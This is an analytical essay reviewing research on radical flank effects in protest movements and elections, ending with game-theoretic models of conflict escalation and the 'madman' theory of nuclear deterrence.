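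Even if the radicals did bring in the money, donors may not have given because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. A company that feared riots had a reason to pay moderates regardless of its opinion of them, like the companies bidding for PrivacyPlus under threat from Stryker. Donation records don't show whether donors gave because they thought the Urban League looked reasonable or because they were afraid.

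### Radical tactics and radical agendas

In an experiment, researchers decide who hears about the radicals, so that exposure can't be a result of the moderates' success. Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total.

In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. The researchers independently varied the first group's agenda and tactics. Its agenda was either to improve conditions on factory farms and reduce meat eating, or to end all human use of animals for food and other products. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat lorries and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held peaceful demonstrations to raise awareness.

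Support for this second group averaged 5.25 on a 7-point scale among people who had read about radical tactics, and 5.01 among the others. In the second experiment, 1,656 people read about two climate groups. Those who read that the first group had damaged fossil fuel companies' property and thrown stones at employees' cars rated their support for the second, peaceful group at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 69 among the others. They also said they were more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions.

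Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average). The radicals lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times the size of the moderates' gain.

A radical agenda did not detectably raise support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people outside a movement pay more attention to what a group does than to its stated aims, which the group can word to suit its image.

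The design may also have contributed. The two versions of the climate group differed by 46 points in how radical people found its tactics but by only 26 points in how radical they found its agenda, so the agendas gave a weaker contrast. The moderate climate group mainly wanted to educate the public and help communities prepare, and those aims were hard to place on the same scale as a demand to end all fossil fuel use within a year. In the six policy experiments, where words alone produced an effect, the extreme and mainstream policies were rival answers to the same question.

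Simpson and colleagues argue that the moderate group's tactics looked less radical next to radical ones, which led people to identify with the group more and so support it more. Their data fit this explanation, but they measured identification without manipulating it, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it.

They also warn that their method favoured a contrast, because people read about the two groups in quick succession. With more time between them, readers might instead have blended their impression of the radicals into their view of the moderates, which psychologists call assimilation. There was a hint of this in the climate experiment, where the radicals' remaining effect was negative once the researchers accounted for the belief that other people supported the moderate group.

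### Why two similar experiments disagreed

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) independently tested the same idea in *The Radical Flank*. In their first study, 485 people in Britain read one of three versions of a made-up news article about two groups protesting against a university's decision to serve less environmentally friendly food. In two versions, the main group held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. The smaller group also protested peacefully in one of these, but in the other it harassed people who ignored its petition and held a demonstration at which a security guard was injured. In the third version, both groups were violent.

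Support for the peaceful group averaged 4.12 out of 7 when it was presented alongside a violent group and 3.36 when it was presented alongside another peaceful one, a difference of half a standard deviation. Support for the violent group was not significantly lower alongside a peaceful group than alongside another violent one.

The second study produced nearly the opposite pattern. In it, 455 Americans read about two groups opposing fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, in Uintah County. Support for the peaceful group was only 0.16 standard deviations higher when the other group was violent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Support for the violent group fell from 2.70 when it appeared beside another violent group to 1.91 when it appeared beside the peaceful one.

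Dasch and colleagues suggest that the groups' history may have mattered. People in the fracking study learned that the two groups had formed when one group split over tactics, whereas the university article mentioned no shared past. Readers' views also differed between the studies. Nearly everyone in the British study was sympathetic to environmental causes, with fewer than 7% at or below the midpoint of the scale, while views in the fracking study were more varied. In the fracking study, the peaceful group gained about half a point among sympathetic readers and nothing among resistant ones. If moderates gain mainly among sympathisers, the British study should have found the larger average gain, as it did. But the difference between sympathetic and resistant readers could be due to chance, so this explanation is tentative.

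The two studies' results also differ less than they appear to. When Dasch and colleagues adjusted for how much each person liked the other group, they found a gain for the moderates and a loss for the radicals in both studies.

One result doesn't fit the usual account of the contrast effect. When the other group was violent, readers in the university study rated the peaceful group as slightly more radical and violent, yet supported it more. In the fracking study, the rating hardly changed. Perhaps the peaceful group gained support because it was the obvious choice for people who cared about the cause and disliked violence, rather than because it looked milder.

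Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the university study with 127 Americans and found almost no effect. With that many people, the replication had a good chance of detecting a gain of half a standard deviation, but its margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.3 to a gain of about 0.4. It therefore casts doubt on the size of the original result without ruling out the smaller gains that Simpson and colleagues found. Kane's sample was also less conservative than the original and had a smaller share of women.

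| Experiment | People compared | Moderates' gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Climate groups | 1,656 | 0.14 |
| University food, Britain | 319 | 0.50 |
| Fracking | 305 | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| University food, American replication | 127 | 0.03 (could be chance) |

Reading about radicals raised support for the moderates by about 0.17 standard deviations on average, weighting these experiments by their number of participants. If we picked one person who had read about radicals and one who hadn't, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 55% of the time. The average may be too high because it leaves out one experiment on climate protests. That paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies*, found no evidence that a moderate group gained from extreme protests.

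### Climate protest outside the laboratory

People learn about real protests through months of news coverage, often in hostile newspapers. In 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked roads and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. Ostarek and colleagues polled the public just before and just after one wave of the group's protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund gives money to disruptive climate groups, so it has an interest in the result.

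A before-and-after comparison can't show what Friends of the Earth's support would have been without the protests. The rise of 3.3 percentage points is modest, but it is in the direction we would expect from the experiments.

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) followed two groups over a longer period. Fridays for Future mostly held authorised demonstrations, while Last Generation blocked traffic without warning and vandalised property. The researchers used a language model to classify attitudes towards Fridays for Future in 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets, after checking its judgements against those of human coders.

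They compared how comments about the moderate Fridays for Future changed after coverage of the radical Last Generation and after coverage of Fridays for Future itself. On left-leaning sites, every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days raised the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future by 7%, while ten articles about Fridays for Future lowered them by 10%. The pattern reversed on right-leaning sites, where ten articles about Last Generation lowered the odds by 5% and ten about Fridays for Future raised them by 4%.

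News articles in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets became relatively more favourable to Fridays for Future after coverage of Last Generation. This was mostly because their tone towards Fridays for Future became less favourable after heavy coverage of that group, but stayed about the same after coverage of Last Generation. The researchers define this as a positive radical flank effect, although the tone towards the more moderate group only held steady.

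None of the gains lasted. Over the whole period, the odds of left-leaning comments being more favourable to Fridays for Future rose by only 7% for every 100 articles about Last Generation, compared with 14% for every 100 about Fridays for Future itself. People who comment on news sites are unusually engaged, so the wider public may have reacted less strongly in both directions. Still, a gain that fades over months is closer to a range effect than to a lasting shift in the Overton window.

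### Do radicals discredit the whole movement?

Critics of radical protest often argue that the public doesn't distinguish between groups, so people angry about a blocked road turn against climate policy in general. Evidence that Friends of the Earth gained a few points doesn't refute this, because a movement's moderate groups could gain members while public support for its policies falls.

Some experiments support the critics. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found in six experiments that extreme protest made people identify less with causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Feinberg and Willer also worked on the experiments in which moderates gained. *Extreme Protest Tactics* reports that blockades and damage to infrastructure reduced people's support for a carbon tax and their willingness to join the climate movement,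 with larger reductions for more extreme protests.

Other experiments found that radical tactics can turn people against the activists without reducing support for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian students and one with 511 people in Britain. Disruptive protests could alienate people from the protesters, but the researchers found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action. Joly likewise found that people disliked obstructive protests but did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals. Simpson and colleagues found no sign in either of their experiments that radical tactics reduced support for the broader cause.

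Studies of real events are just as divided. In studies that Dasch and colleagues review, a riot during anti-austerity protests in Barcelona reduced support for the movement, and the Green Party won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage. But a review of 50 studies concluded that climate protests shift opinion and media coverage without causing a backlash, especially when disruptive and traditional tactics appear together, according to The Daily Climate's *Climate protests may shape politics more than you think*.

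Mayrhofer and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the conflicting findings on disruptive climate protest. Most of the studies that find harm measure people's first reaction to an invented group, while studies of real groups more often find no harm or some benefit. Annoyance may be strongest at first and then wear off.

Just Stop Oil is a good test because it was so disliked. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports that only 16% of the British public viewed the group favourably. Yet concern about climate change stayed high throughout its campaign.

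Public opinion turned against Just Stop Oil's demand for a ban on new oil and gas licences for a while. In May 2023 more people supported a ban than opposed one, but by July opponents were ahead. By February 2025 supporters led again. Berglund and colleagues think the Conservative government's arguments about energy security caused the shift against a ban, since it came mainly from Conservative voters and few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. In their own small survey, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 of 250 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

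That finding may also help explain why radical agendas had so little effect in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues. People have to know what a demand is before it can widen the range of options they consider. Just Stop Oil's tactics got it into the newspapers, but the coverage was mostly about the tactics.

The clearest harm was that the government cited Just Stop Oil to justify new legal restrictions on protest, which can also affect moderate groups. Only 29% of people in a 2023 survey wanted prison sentences for nonviolent disruptive protest such as blocking a road, but a majority in a 2024 survey welcomed the harsh sentences given to Just Stop Oil's members.

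### When a radical flank helps

Moderates are most likely to gain when people see them as separate from the radicals, so their opponents have a reason to link the two. In 2023 the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", since Labour also wanted to stop issuing new oil and gas licences. If voters believed him, the protests would have made Labour's position look more extreme. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more if they openly distance themselves from the radicals, but didn't test this. The fracking study gives some reason to doubt it, because its participants knew the groups had split and the moderates still gained little.

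The audience also matters. In Germany, coverage of the radicals helped the moderates among commenters on left-leaning sites and hurt them among those on right-leaning ones. The fracking study found weaker evidence of the same pattern. Simpson and colleagues, however, found that the gain didn't depend on whether people were Republicans or Democrats, possibly because their participants read neutral descriptions of both groups, while readers of a right-leaning newspaper learn about the protests from its coverage. A radical flank probably helps a movement less when it needs to win over opponents than when it needs to mobilise sympathisers.

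The village resident has a further difficulty because she is the one asking for 20. In nearly all of these studies, one group was extreme and a different group benefited, while the extreme group was usually harmed. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda by itself cut support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53 out of 7. If the resident demands 20 herself, the councillors may like a limit of 30 slightly more but like her much less, which will hurt her when she later argues for 30. She would do better if a neighbour asked for 20 and she then proposed 30 as a separate idea.

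## Do rivals themselves move toward the centre?

A neighbour who asks for a speed limit of 20 may make 30 look moderate without changing what anyone else wants. A rival shopkeeper who wants 50 has become more moderate only if he starts asking for something lower, such as 40. Contrast effects concern how people judge a position, so evidence of them doesn't show whether a rival will give up his own.

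Politicians usually need a reason to move, and in an election the obvious reason is votes. An extreme newcomer can take that reason away.

### A newcomer at the edge

Suppose voters' preferred positions are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, and everyone votes for the nearest party. One party stands at 40 and another at 70. The halfway point between them is 55, so the party at 70 wins the 45% of voters above it. If that party moved to 60, the halfway point would drop to 50 and it would win 50%.

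A third party then enters at 90. Voters above 80 are now closer to the newcomer, so the party at 70 keeps only those between 55 and 80, or 25%. If it moves to 60, it wins those between 50 and 75, which is still 25%, because it gains 5 points from the party at 40 and loses 5 to the newcomer. Its share is always half the distance between its two neighbours, so it wins 25% anywhere between 40 and 90. It therefore no longer gains votes by moving toward the centre, though the newcomer may have made it look more moderate.

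If the top two parties go through to a run-off, the party at 70 has a reason to stay put. It leads the newcomer by 25% to 20%, but if it moved inward past 60, the newcomer would overtake it and take its place in the run-off. In the run-off, the newcomer is gone and a moderate position wins votes again, so the party's best hope is to keep its position in the first round and look moderate in the second.

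The example exaggerates by spreading voters evenly. If more of them are near the centre than near the edge, moving inward still wins votes, though fewer than before the newcomer arrived. The example also assumes that everyone votes, but a party's core supporters may stay at home if it moves too far from them, which discourages moderation even without a newcomer.

Parties also have aims besides winning votes at the next election. A party may want to seem respectable so that a larger one will accept it as a coalition partner. Glazer (1998), in *Strategic Positioning and Campaigning*, notes that large moderate parties may refuse to deal with extreme ones. He also describes voters who back an extreme party to show the likely winner which way they want it to move. If the winner responds as they hope, it moves away from the centre and towards the extreme party.

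### Le Pen and Zemmour

Marine Le Pen, who led the far-right National Rally, faced a newcomer of this kind in the 2022 French presidential election. Éric Zemmour, a former newspaper columnist, campaigned on the "great replacement", the conspiracy theory that immigrants are supplanting the native French, and promised a ministry of "remigration". By October 2021 he had caught up with Le Pen in the polls, according to the think tank Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2021).

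Le Pen had spent years trying to make her party respectable. In a later report, Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2022) judged that Zemmour was taking some of her voters but also helping that effort, because he was more radical than she was. Alduy (2022) recounts in *Zemmour and Le Pen* that Le Pen drew the contrast herself, calling him "too radical" and saying he was surrounded by "a group of Nazis".

Marine Le Pen's image improved. Ifop's *Les traits d'image de M. Le Pen et E. Zemmour* (2022) gives poll results from before and after Éric Zemmour's rise in the autumn of 2021.

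| Share of French people who said Le Pen... | September 2020 | March 2021 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| worried them | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| was attached to democratic values | 46% | 48% | 53% |
| was close to people's concerns | 48% | 47% | 56% |

Worry about Le Pen fell by 4 points in the six months before March 2021, when Zemmour was not yet a contender, and by another 4 in the following eleven months. That looks more like a continuing trend than an effect of his arrival. The share who thought her close to people's concerns rose only in the second period, but she was also campaigning hard on the cost of living then.

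If Zemmour made Le Pen look less frightening by contrast, worry about her should have fallen as worry about him rose. In February, Ifop found that 49% of people were worried by him and 52% by her. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and Zemmour, who had admired Vladimir Putin, opposed taking in Ukrainian refugees. *Marine Le Pen, Éric Zemmour* (Ivaldi, 2022) cites a late March survey in which 65% were worried by him and 51% by her. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different surveys, but it gives little support to a contrast effect.

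Le Pen's programme changed less than her image. Ivaldi writes that Zemmour's radicalism "recentred" her, but finds that her 22 proposals barely changed the party's traditional line on immigration, security and preference for French nationals. On Europe, she replaced open confrontation with a plan to put national law above EU law, which Ivaldi sees as a quieter way of challenging the same institutions. Two thirds of her economic and social proposals, a record share for the party, concerned redistribution, health and welfare, but she had begun moving that way by 2012.

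She also kept her programme almost unchanged between the two rounds, but she changed the presentation, for instance with a new poster that left out her surname and her party's name. This is close to what we would expect from the run-off example.

Marine Le Pen's earlier efforts to seem moderate may have contributed to Zemmour's rise. Ifop (2021) suggested that some National Rally voters disliked her move towards the centre and saw him as a way to replace her.

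Schir and Laruelle (2022) note in *Eric Zemmour, The New Face of the French Far Right* that Le Pen lost the run-off with almost 42% of the vote, the best result a far-right candidate had achieved in France. Yet the University of Montpellier's *Marine Le Pen* finds that her first-round support came largely from the same places as in 2017, and that there were gaps in that support where a softer image might have won new voters.

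The reputation of Le Pen's party had hardly softened. In the surveys Ivaldi cites, 58% of people called it a danger to democracy in 2017, and 57% called it a danger to the Republic in April 2022. That December, the *Baromètre d'image du RN* (2022) reported that Le Pen had gained from the contrast with Zemmour, but 54% still thought she herself was a danger to democracy.

### When a radical party wins seats

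Zemmour's party won no seats in the parliamentary elections that followed. A radical party that enters parliament gets more money and attention, so other parties have more reason to fear it.

It is hard to tell whether mainstream parties are responding to a radical party itself or to public opinion. If the public turns against immigration, radical right parties will win more votes and mainstream parties will toughen their policies, even if neither pays any attention to the other. Abou-Chadi and Krause (2018), in *The Causal Effect of Radical Right Success on Mainstream Parties' Policy Positions*, got around this by comparing cases where a radical right party won just enough votes to enter parliament with cases where it fell just short. In Greece, for example, a party with 2.9% of the vote gets no seats, while one with 3.1% gets several. Public opinion should be much the same in either case,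 so a sharp difference in what mainstream parties do next probably comes from the radical party's presence in parliament.

Abou-Chadi and Krause used a regression discontinuity design to compare elections in which a radical right party narrowly entered parliament with elections in which one narrowly missed out. They covered 23 European countries between 1980 and 2014 and measured how far mainstream parties' manifestos shifted on multiculturalism from one election to the next. Mainstream parties moved further towards a radical right party's position when that party had entered parliament. The difference was about twice the standard deviation of all the shifts in the sample, and about as large as the gap between the main Dutch centre-right and centre-left parties in 2010.

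The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The main estimate relies on only 32 cases just above the threshold, against 214 below it, and other versions of the calculation give effects up to 60% larger. The estimate also applies only to radical parties that barely cleared the threshold, and it measures changes in manifestos, not laws.

Mainstream parties on both the left and the right moved towards the radical right. This took centre-right parties further from the centre and may have brought left-wing parties closer to it, at least on this issue. But the radical parties in this study had to win seats to cause these shifts, and winning seats is much harder than making an extreme demand.

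Voters may move apart at the same time. Bischof and Wagner followed a panel of Dutch voters and found that people on both sides became more extreme after a radical right party entered parliament in 2002. Surveys from 17 countries also suggested a lasting effect. If fewer voters remain in the centre, parties have fewer votes to gain by moving there.

### When the other party nominates an extremist

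American elections provide better evidence that an extremist can make an opponent more moderate. *Strategic Policy Responsiveness to Opponent Platforms* (Schönenberger, 2023) studies members of the House of Representatives whose challengers had won close primaries. It uses donation records from 1980 to 2018 to estimate which of the two leading primary candidates was more extreme. Because luck largely decides a very close primary, members who faced an extremist should otherwise resemble those who faced a moderate.

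He then looked at how the members voted in Congress between the primary and the general election. Those facing an extremist voted a quarter of a standard deviation more moderately and were 6–8% more likely to break with their party on divisive votes. Retiring members and those in safe seats didn't react, which suggests that the others were trying to win votes.

Neither the simple election example nor Welch's model of mutual extremism predicts this result. In the example, a party gains just as much by moving toward the centre wherever its opponent stands, and in Welch's model, one party's extremism lets the other stay extreme. Schönenberger thinks members weigh the swing voters they could win against the core supporters they could lose. An extremist nominee from the other party leaves more swing voters to be won.

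We can't tell from his comparison how much of the difference comes from members moderating against extremists. Some may instead have become more partisan against moderate challengers, to avoid looking like them. The reaction was in fact strongest when the more moderate of the two possible challengers was close to the member's own position.

Whatever moderation an extremist gets from rivals, the extremist's own party also does much worse in elections. Hall (2015), in *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?*, found that nominating the more extreme candidate in a close House primary lowered a party's share of the general-election vote by about 9–13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by at least 35 points.

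Suppose a member of Congress stands at 70 and a moderate challenger at 40, each with an even chance of winning. The winner's position is 55 on average. If the challenger's party nominates someone at 20 instead, the member moves to 66, but the challenger's chance of winning falls to 15%. The average then rises to about 59, which is worse for the challenger's party, even though its opponent has become more moderate.

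### Losing now to win later

A party may accept such a loss if it expects to gain from it in later elections, as in the tactical extremism that Eguia and Giovannoni describe. In their account, voters trust the party less than its rival to run mainstream policies, so copying the rival doesn't help. If the party sticks to an alternative for several elections, it can develop expertise in that policy and a reputation for it.

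For example, a party might have a 40% chance of winning any election on a mainstream platform and a 20% chance on an extreme one, rising to 80% in later elections if voters tire of mainstream policies. Over two elections, the mainstream platform wins 0.8 times on average. The extreme platform does better only if there is more than a two-thirds chance that voters tire before the second election. If the party looks three elections ahead, that chance only has to be above one half. The gamble therefore suits patient parties with weak prospects, and it depends on their rivals failing.

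Barry Goldwater's Republicans fit the description. Democrats had built the popular welfare programmes of the 1930s, and moderate Republicans could offer only to run them. The *Online Appendix for Tactical Extremism* (Eguia and Giovannoni, 2018) quotes Goldwater as writing, "We cannot win as a dime-store copy of the opposition's platform." The writer William F. Buckley, who campaigned for him, predicted defeat and argued that the campaign's purpose was to win recruits for future elections.

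Goldwater lost 44 states in 1964, but Eguia and Giovannoni count his campaign as a success because it built a conservative movement, gave Ronald Reagan his first national exposure and helped bring small-government conservatism into the mainstream. The share of Americans calling themselves liberals fell by a quarter after 1965 and didn't recover for four decades.

But Reagan didn't become president until 1981, and by then the Vietnam War and the inflation of the 1970s had damaged trust in government. Republicans had also regained the presidency in 1968 with Richard Nixon, a more moderate candidate. It is hard to know how much Goldwater's defeat contributed to Reagan's victory.

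Britain's Labour Party made a similar gamble in 1983 under Michael Foot and lost badly. Its left wing had expected Margaret Thatcher's policies to fail, but the economy grew strongly during her second term. Labour then moved back to the centre and won in 1997. Eguia and Giovannoni's third case, Labour under Jeremy Corbyn, was undecided when they wrote in 2018. Labour lost heavily in 2019 and returned to power in 2024 under Keir Starmer, who had moved it back towards the centre.

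In both British cases, the party that had taken the extreme position eventually moved, rather than its rival. Tactical extremism doesn't require the rival to moderate, because the extreme party is waiting for voters to move toward its position.

### Extremists in a conflict

Two countries in a dispute each react to what they expect the other to do, rather than competing for swing voters. An extremist can influence both countries by changing those expectations. The economists Baliga and Sjöström model this in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*.

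The leaders of countries A and B choose at the same time between an aggressive act, such as sending troops to a disputed border, and a peaceful one. Aggression costs a leader c, and only he knows how much that is. If he is aggressive while the other is peaceful, he gains μ. If he is peaceful while the other is aggressive, he loses d. When the chance of the other being aggressive is p, his net gain from aggression is

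μ − c + (d − μ)p

Suppose that c is 4 for a particular leader. The table shows what he gains or loses by choosing aggression over peace.

| Situation | μ | d | Net gain if p is 25% | Net gain if p is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being caught off guard is the greater concern | 2 | 6 | −1 | +1 |
| Gaining an advantage is the greater concern | 6 | 2 | +1 | −1 |

In the first situation, a leader is aggressive if he expects aggression, so fear can spiral, as it did before the First World War. In the second, he backs down if he expects aggression and takes advantage if he expects peace. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the period before the Second World War, when a lack of deterrence emboldened Hitler. Economists call the leaders' actions strategic complements in the first situation and strategic substitutes in the second.

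Country A also has an extremist, who knows how much aggression would hurt his own leader and can only make public statements. He may be a hawk, who wants his leader to be aggressive, or a dove, who wants him to be peaceful. Either way, he would like country B to be peaceful. Everyone knows what the extremist wants, but they still listen to him because his decision to speak reveals something about A's leader.

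In the first situation, a hawk provokes B only when leader A is wavering and would turn aggressive out of fear of B. He keeps quiet if leader A will stay peaceful whatever happens, or if leader A will be aggressive anyway, since a provocation would then only make B more aggressive. When B hears the provocation, it concludes that A is about to become aggressive and, unless B's leader is peaceful whatever happens, prepares to do the same. Leader A expects this and becomes aggressive too.

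The hawk does harm even when he says nothing. B infers from his silence that leader A isn't one of the waverers, who would have been peaceful without a hawk, and so B becomes more suspicious. Both leaders would be better off without the hawk, however hawkish they are.

Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising. Another is the attacks that militants backed by Pakistan's intelligence agency carried out in India when Pakistan's leaders were occupied elsewhere or wanted better relations.

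The two leaders might try to agree to ignore such provocations. But each wants the other to stand down, whether or not he plans to do so himself, so neither can trust the other's appeal for calm. A leader who doesn't respond may also look weak at home.

A dove has no influence in the first situation. He wants both sides to be peaceful, so he would always send whatever message calmed B, and B learns nothing from a message that never varies. In the second situation, he can have influence by holding a peace rally when leader A would otherwise be aggressive but might back down. B takes the rally as a sign that A will yield, and becomes more aggressive. A expects this and yields. Baliga and Sjöström suggest the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as an example. By their account, it favoured unilateral disarmament even if that meant yielding to communism.

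A hawk is powerless in this second situation, because anything that made B more aggressive would make his own leader back down.

| Extremist in country A | When each side answers aggression with aggression | When each side backs down from aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Both sides become more aggressive | No effect |
| Dove | No effect | A yields and B hardens |

In this basic model, an extremist who has any effect makes the opposing country more aggressive. He can make only his own side more peaceful. In the model, therefore, extreme threats cannot soften an enemy.

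Extremists can sometimes moderate rivals once Baliga and Sjöström relax the model's assumptions. If leader A isn't sure how B reacts to aggression, a provocation will sometimes make B back down, and a peace rally will sometimes calm both sides. But if B is very likely to back down, A has less to fear and no longer turns aggressive, so the hawk loses his influence. The extremist in the model can also only talk, and he can't persuade anyone that aggression is wrong or not worthwhile.

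It is hard to tell which situation a real conflict resembles, and the two sides may respond differently. Baliga and Sjöström cite research on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict by Jaeger and Paserman, who found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence either had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. During the Cold War, people disagreed about whether toughness would make the Soviet Union back down or become more aggressive.

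## Why would a reputation for calculation deter an enemy?

The two leaders in Baliga and Sjöström's model act at the same time. In deterrence, an enemy first decides whether to attack, and the defender then decides whether to retaliate. Before he decides, the enemy has to guess whether the defender would retaliate, and her reputation affects his guess.

### Three premises

The argument is that a defender who weighs consequences will retaliate if that leaves her better off than accepting the attack, and that nobody can provoke her into retaliating when it would leave her worse off. She would also spare an enemy who complies, because she would lose something by striking him and gain nothing. An enemy who believes this expects to suffer if he attacks and to be safe if he doesn't.

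A leader who is hard to provoke has an advantage against enemies who want a fight. In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017), Sandeep Baliga argues that Al Qaeda was trying to win broader support among moderate Muslims by provoking the United States into a larger war. A leader who answers every provocation lets such a group decide when she goes to war. But an enemy who knows she can't be provoked may look for attacks she won't find worth answering.

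A calculating leader will spare an enemy who complies only while peace serves her better than a surprise attack. If she could destroy his missiles on the ground and end up better off, her calculations would favour attacking, however well he had behaved. The economist Daniel Ellsberg shared Schelling's worry that fear of such an attack could make the Soviet Union strike first. He raised it in a series of lectures on coercion in Boston in 1959, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts*.

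To deter an enemy, a leader has to convince the enemy both that she calculates and that her calculations favour peace. Von Neumann's talk of bombing the Soviet Union immediately would have been more alarming from a careful calculator than from a hothead, because it would imply that the calculator had compared war with peace and preferred war.

### An attack on an island

Suppose the leader of one country is thinking of seizing an island from another. He gains 10 if the defender lets him keep it and loses 30 if she retaliates. If he stays at home, he gains and loses nothing. When he puts the chance of retaliation at p, his average result from attacking is

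10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p

This is negative when p is above 25%, so he stays at home if he thinks retaliation is more likely than that.

If the defender would lose 20 by giving up the island but only 15 in all by retaliating, a calculating defender retaliates. An attacker who knows this expects to lose 30 by attacking and leaves the island alone, so the defender doesn't have to retaliate.

If a calculating defender would lose 40 by retaliating, she gives up the island. The attacker knows this, so he takes the island. But if he thinks she is a little mad, and puts the chance that she will retaliate regardless of what she loses at 30%, he would lose 2 on average by attacking, so he doesn't attack.

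| Defender | Chance of retaliation, as the attacker sees it | His average result from attacking | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating, and retaliating costs her 15 | 100% | −30 | Stays at home |
| Calculating, and retaliating costs her 40 | 0% | +10 | Attacks |
| Seemingly mad, and retaliating costs her 40 | 30% | −2 | Stays at home |

A reputation for calculation deters enemies very well when a country would lose little by retaliating, but not at all when it would lose a lot. Once both superpowers could destroy each other with nuclear weapons, threatening nuclear war over a minor crisis meant threatening suicide. Scott (2005), in *The "Madman" Rhetoric of Richard Nixon*, notes that Henry Kissinger pointed out in 1957 that more powerful weapons make their owners more reluctant to use them.

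How far ahead the defender looks also matters. The attacker could take the island in four slices, each worth 5 to the defender. If she would lose 15 by retaliating and judges each slice separately, she will let all four go and lose 20. If she sees at the start that the attacker will take all four, she will retaliate over the first. Looking ahead can even justify losing 40 by retaliating, if giving up this island would encourage attacks on two more. An enemy who thinks she plans only a day ahead will be bolder than one who thinks she plans years ahead.

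### Making an expensive threat believable

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the printed version of one of the Boston lectures, listed four remedies for threats that seem too harmful to the threatener to carry out. The threatener can commit himself irrevocably, pledge something he would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational. Ellsberg added that Hitler had used the last method by actually being irrational.

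A defender can use the first three without giving up her calculating reputation. Suppose again that retaliating would cost her 40.

- To bind herself, she can arrange for retaliation to follow an attack whether or not she still wants it. Schelling mentions stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path, and putting the means of retaliation in the hands of whoever is most determined to use them.
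- To put up a forfeit, she can promise her other allies that she will defend the island. If they would desert her for breaking the promise, at a cost of 25, then giving up the island costs 45 and retaliating is the cheaper choice.
- To make the attacker unsure, she can hide her costs. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that retaliating would cost her only 15, he faces the same average loss of 2 as he did when he thought she might be mad.

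Hiding her costs is probably the easiest of the three, since it requires no machinery and no promises. This works even if the attacker is certain that she calculates, as long as he can't work out the result himself.

But if the attacker comes anyway, she is much worse off for having bound herself and put up forfeits. She loses 40 if she retaliates or 45 if she backs down, when she could have given up the island and lost 20.

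### The case for seeming mad

People who recommend seeming mad often cite Niccolò Machiavelli, who wrote in the *Discourses* that "at times it is a very wise thing to simulate madness", but his example had little to do with deterrence. Lucius Junius Brutus played the fool so that the king of Rome would think him harmless, and later helped to overthrow the monarchy. The madman strategy requires an enemy to think the madman is dangerous.

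According to *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019), Ellsberg gave the first full account of the strategy in another of his 1959 lectures, "The Political Uses of Madness". He imagined a blackmailer who demands something from another state and threatens war if it refuses. When war would be terrible for both, the blackmailer does better if he is "convincingly mad", which Ellsberg thought he could be in two ways.

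One way to make a threat credible is to be unpredictable. The victim then thinks that the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything", and a 1% chance is enough to deter him if the threatened harm is large. In the island example, an attacker who stands to gain 10 would stay at home if he faced a 1% chance of retaliation and would lose more than 990 from it. Scott quotes Ellsberg as saying that a reputation for "erratic, senseless, schizoid behavior" can be useful for this reason.

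The other is to have strange values. Such a blackmailer may be consistent, but he doesn't mind what he would lose in a war, or he won't accept anything short of total victory. He calculates as carefully as anyone else, but gets different answers because he starts from different values.

Schelling also wrote in 1960 that many of the attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities" in some conflicts, and in 1966 that being cool-headed, or seeming so, doesn't always help. McManus notes that Schelling compared international threats to those of mental patients and an anarchist fanatic, whose threats to kill themselves work because people believe them. Schelling had also pointed out that threats often fail to control madmen, just as they often fail with small children. So seeming mad might protect a leader from other people's threats as well as strengthen his own.

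Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, illustrated the idea with a game of chicken in *On Escalation* (1965). Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Kahn's skilful player gets into the car drunk, wears very dark glasses and, once he is at speed, throws the steering wheel out of the window. The drink and the glasses make him seem mad, but throwing away the wheel is Ellsberg's first remedy, binding oneself, and a sober driver could do it just as well. Kahn saw that the tactic goes badly wrong if the other driver isn't watching or has thrown his own wheel away.

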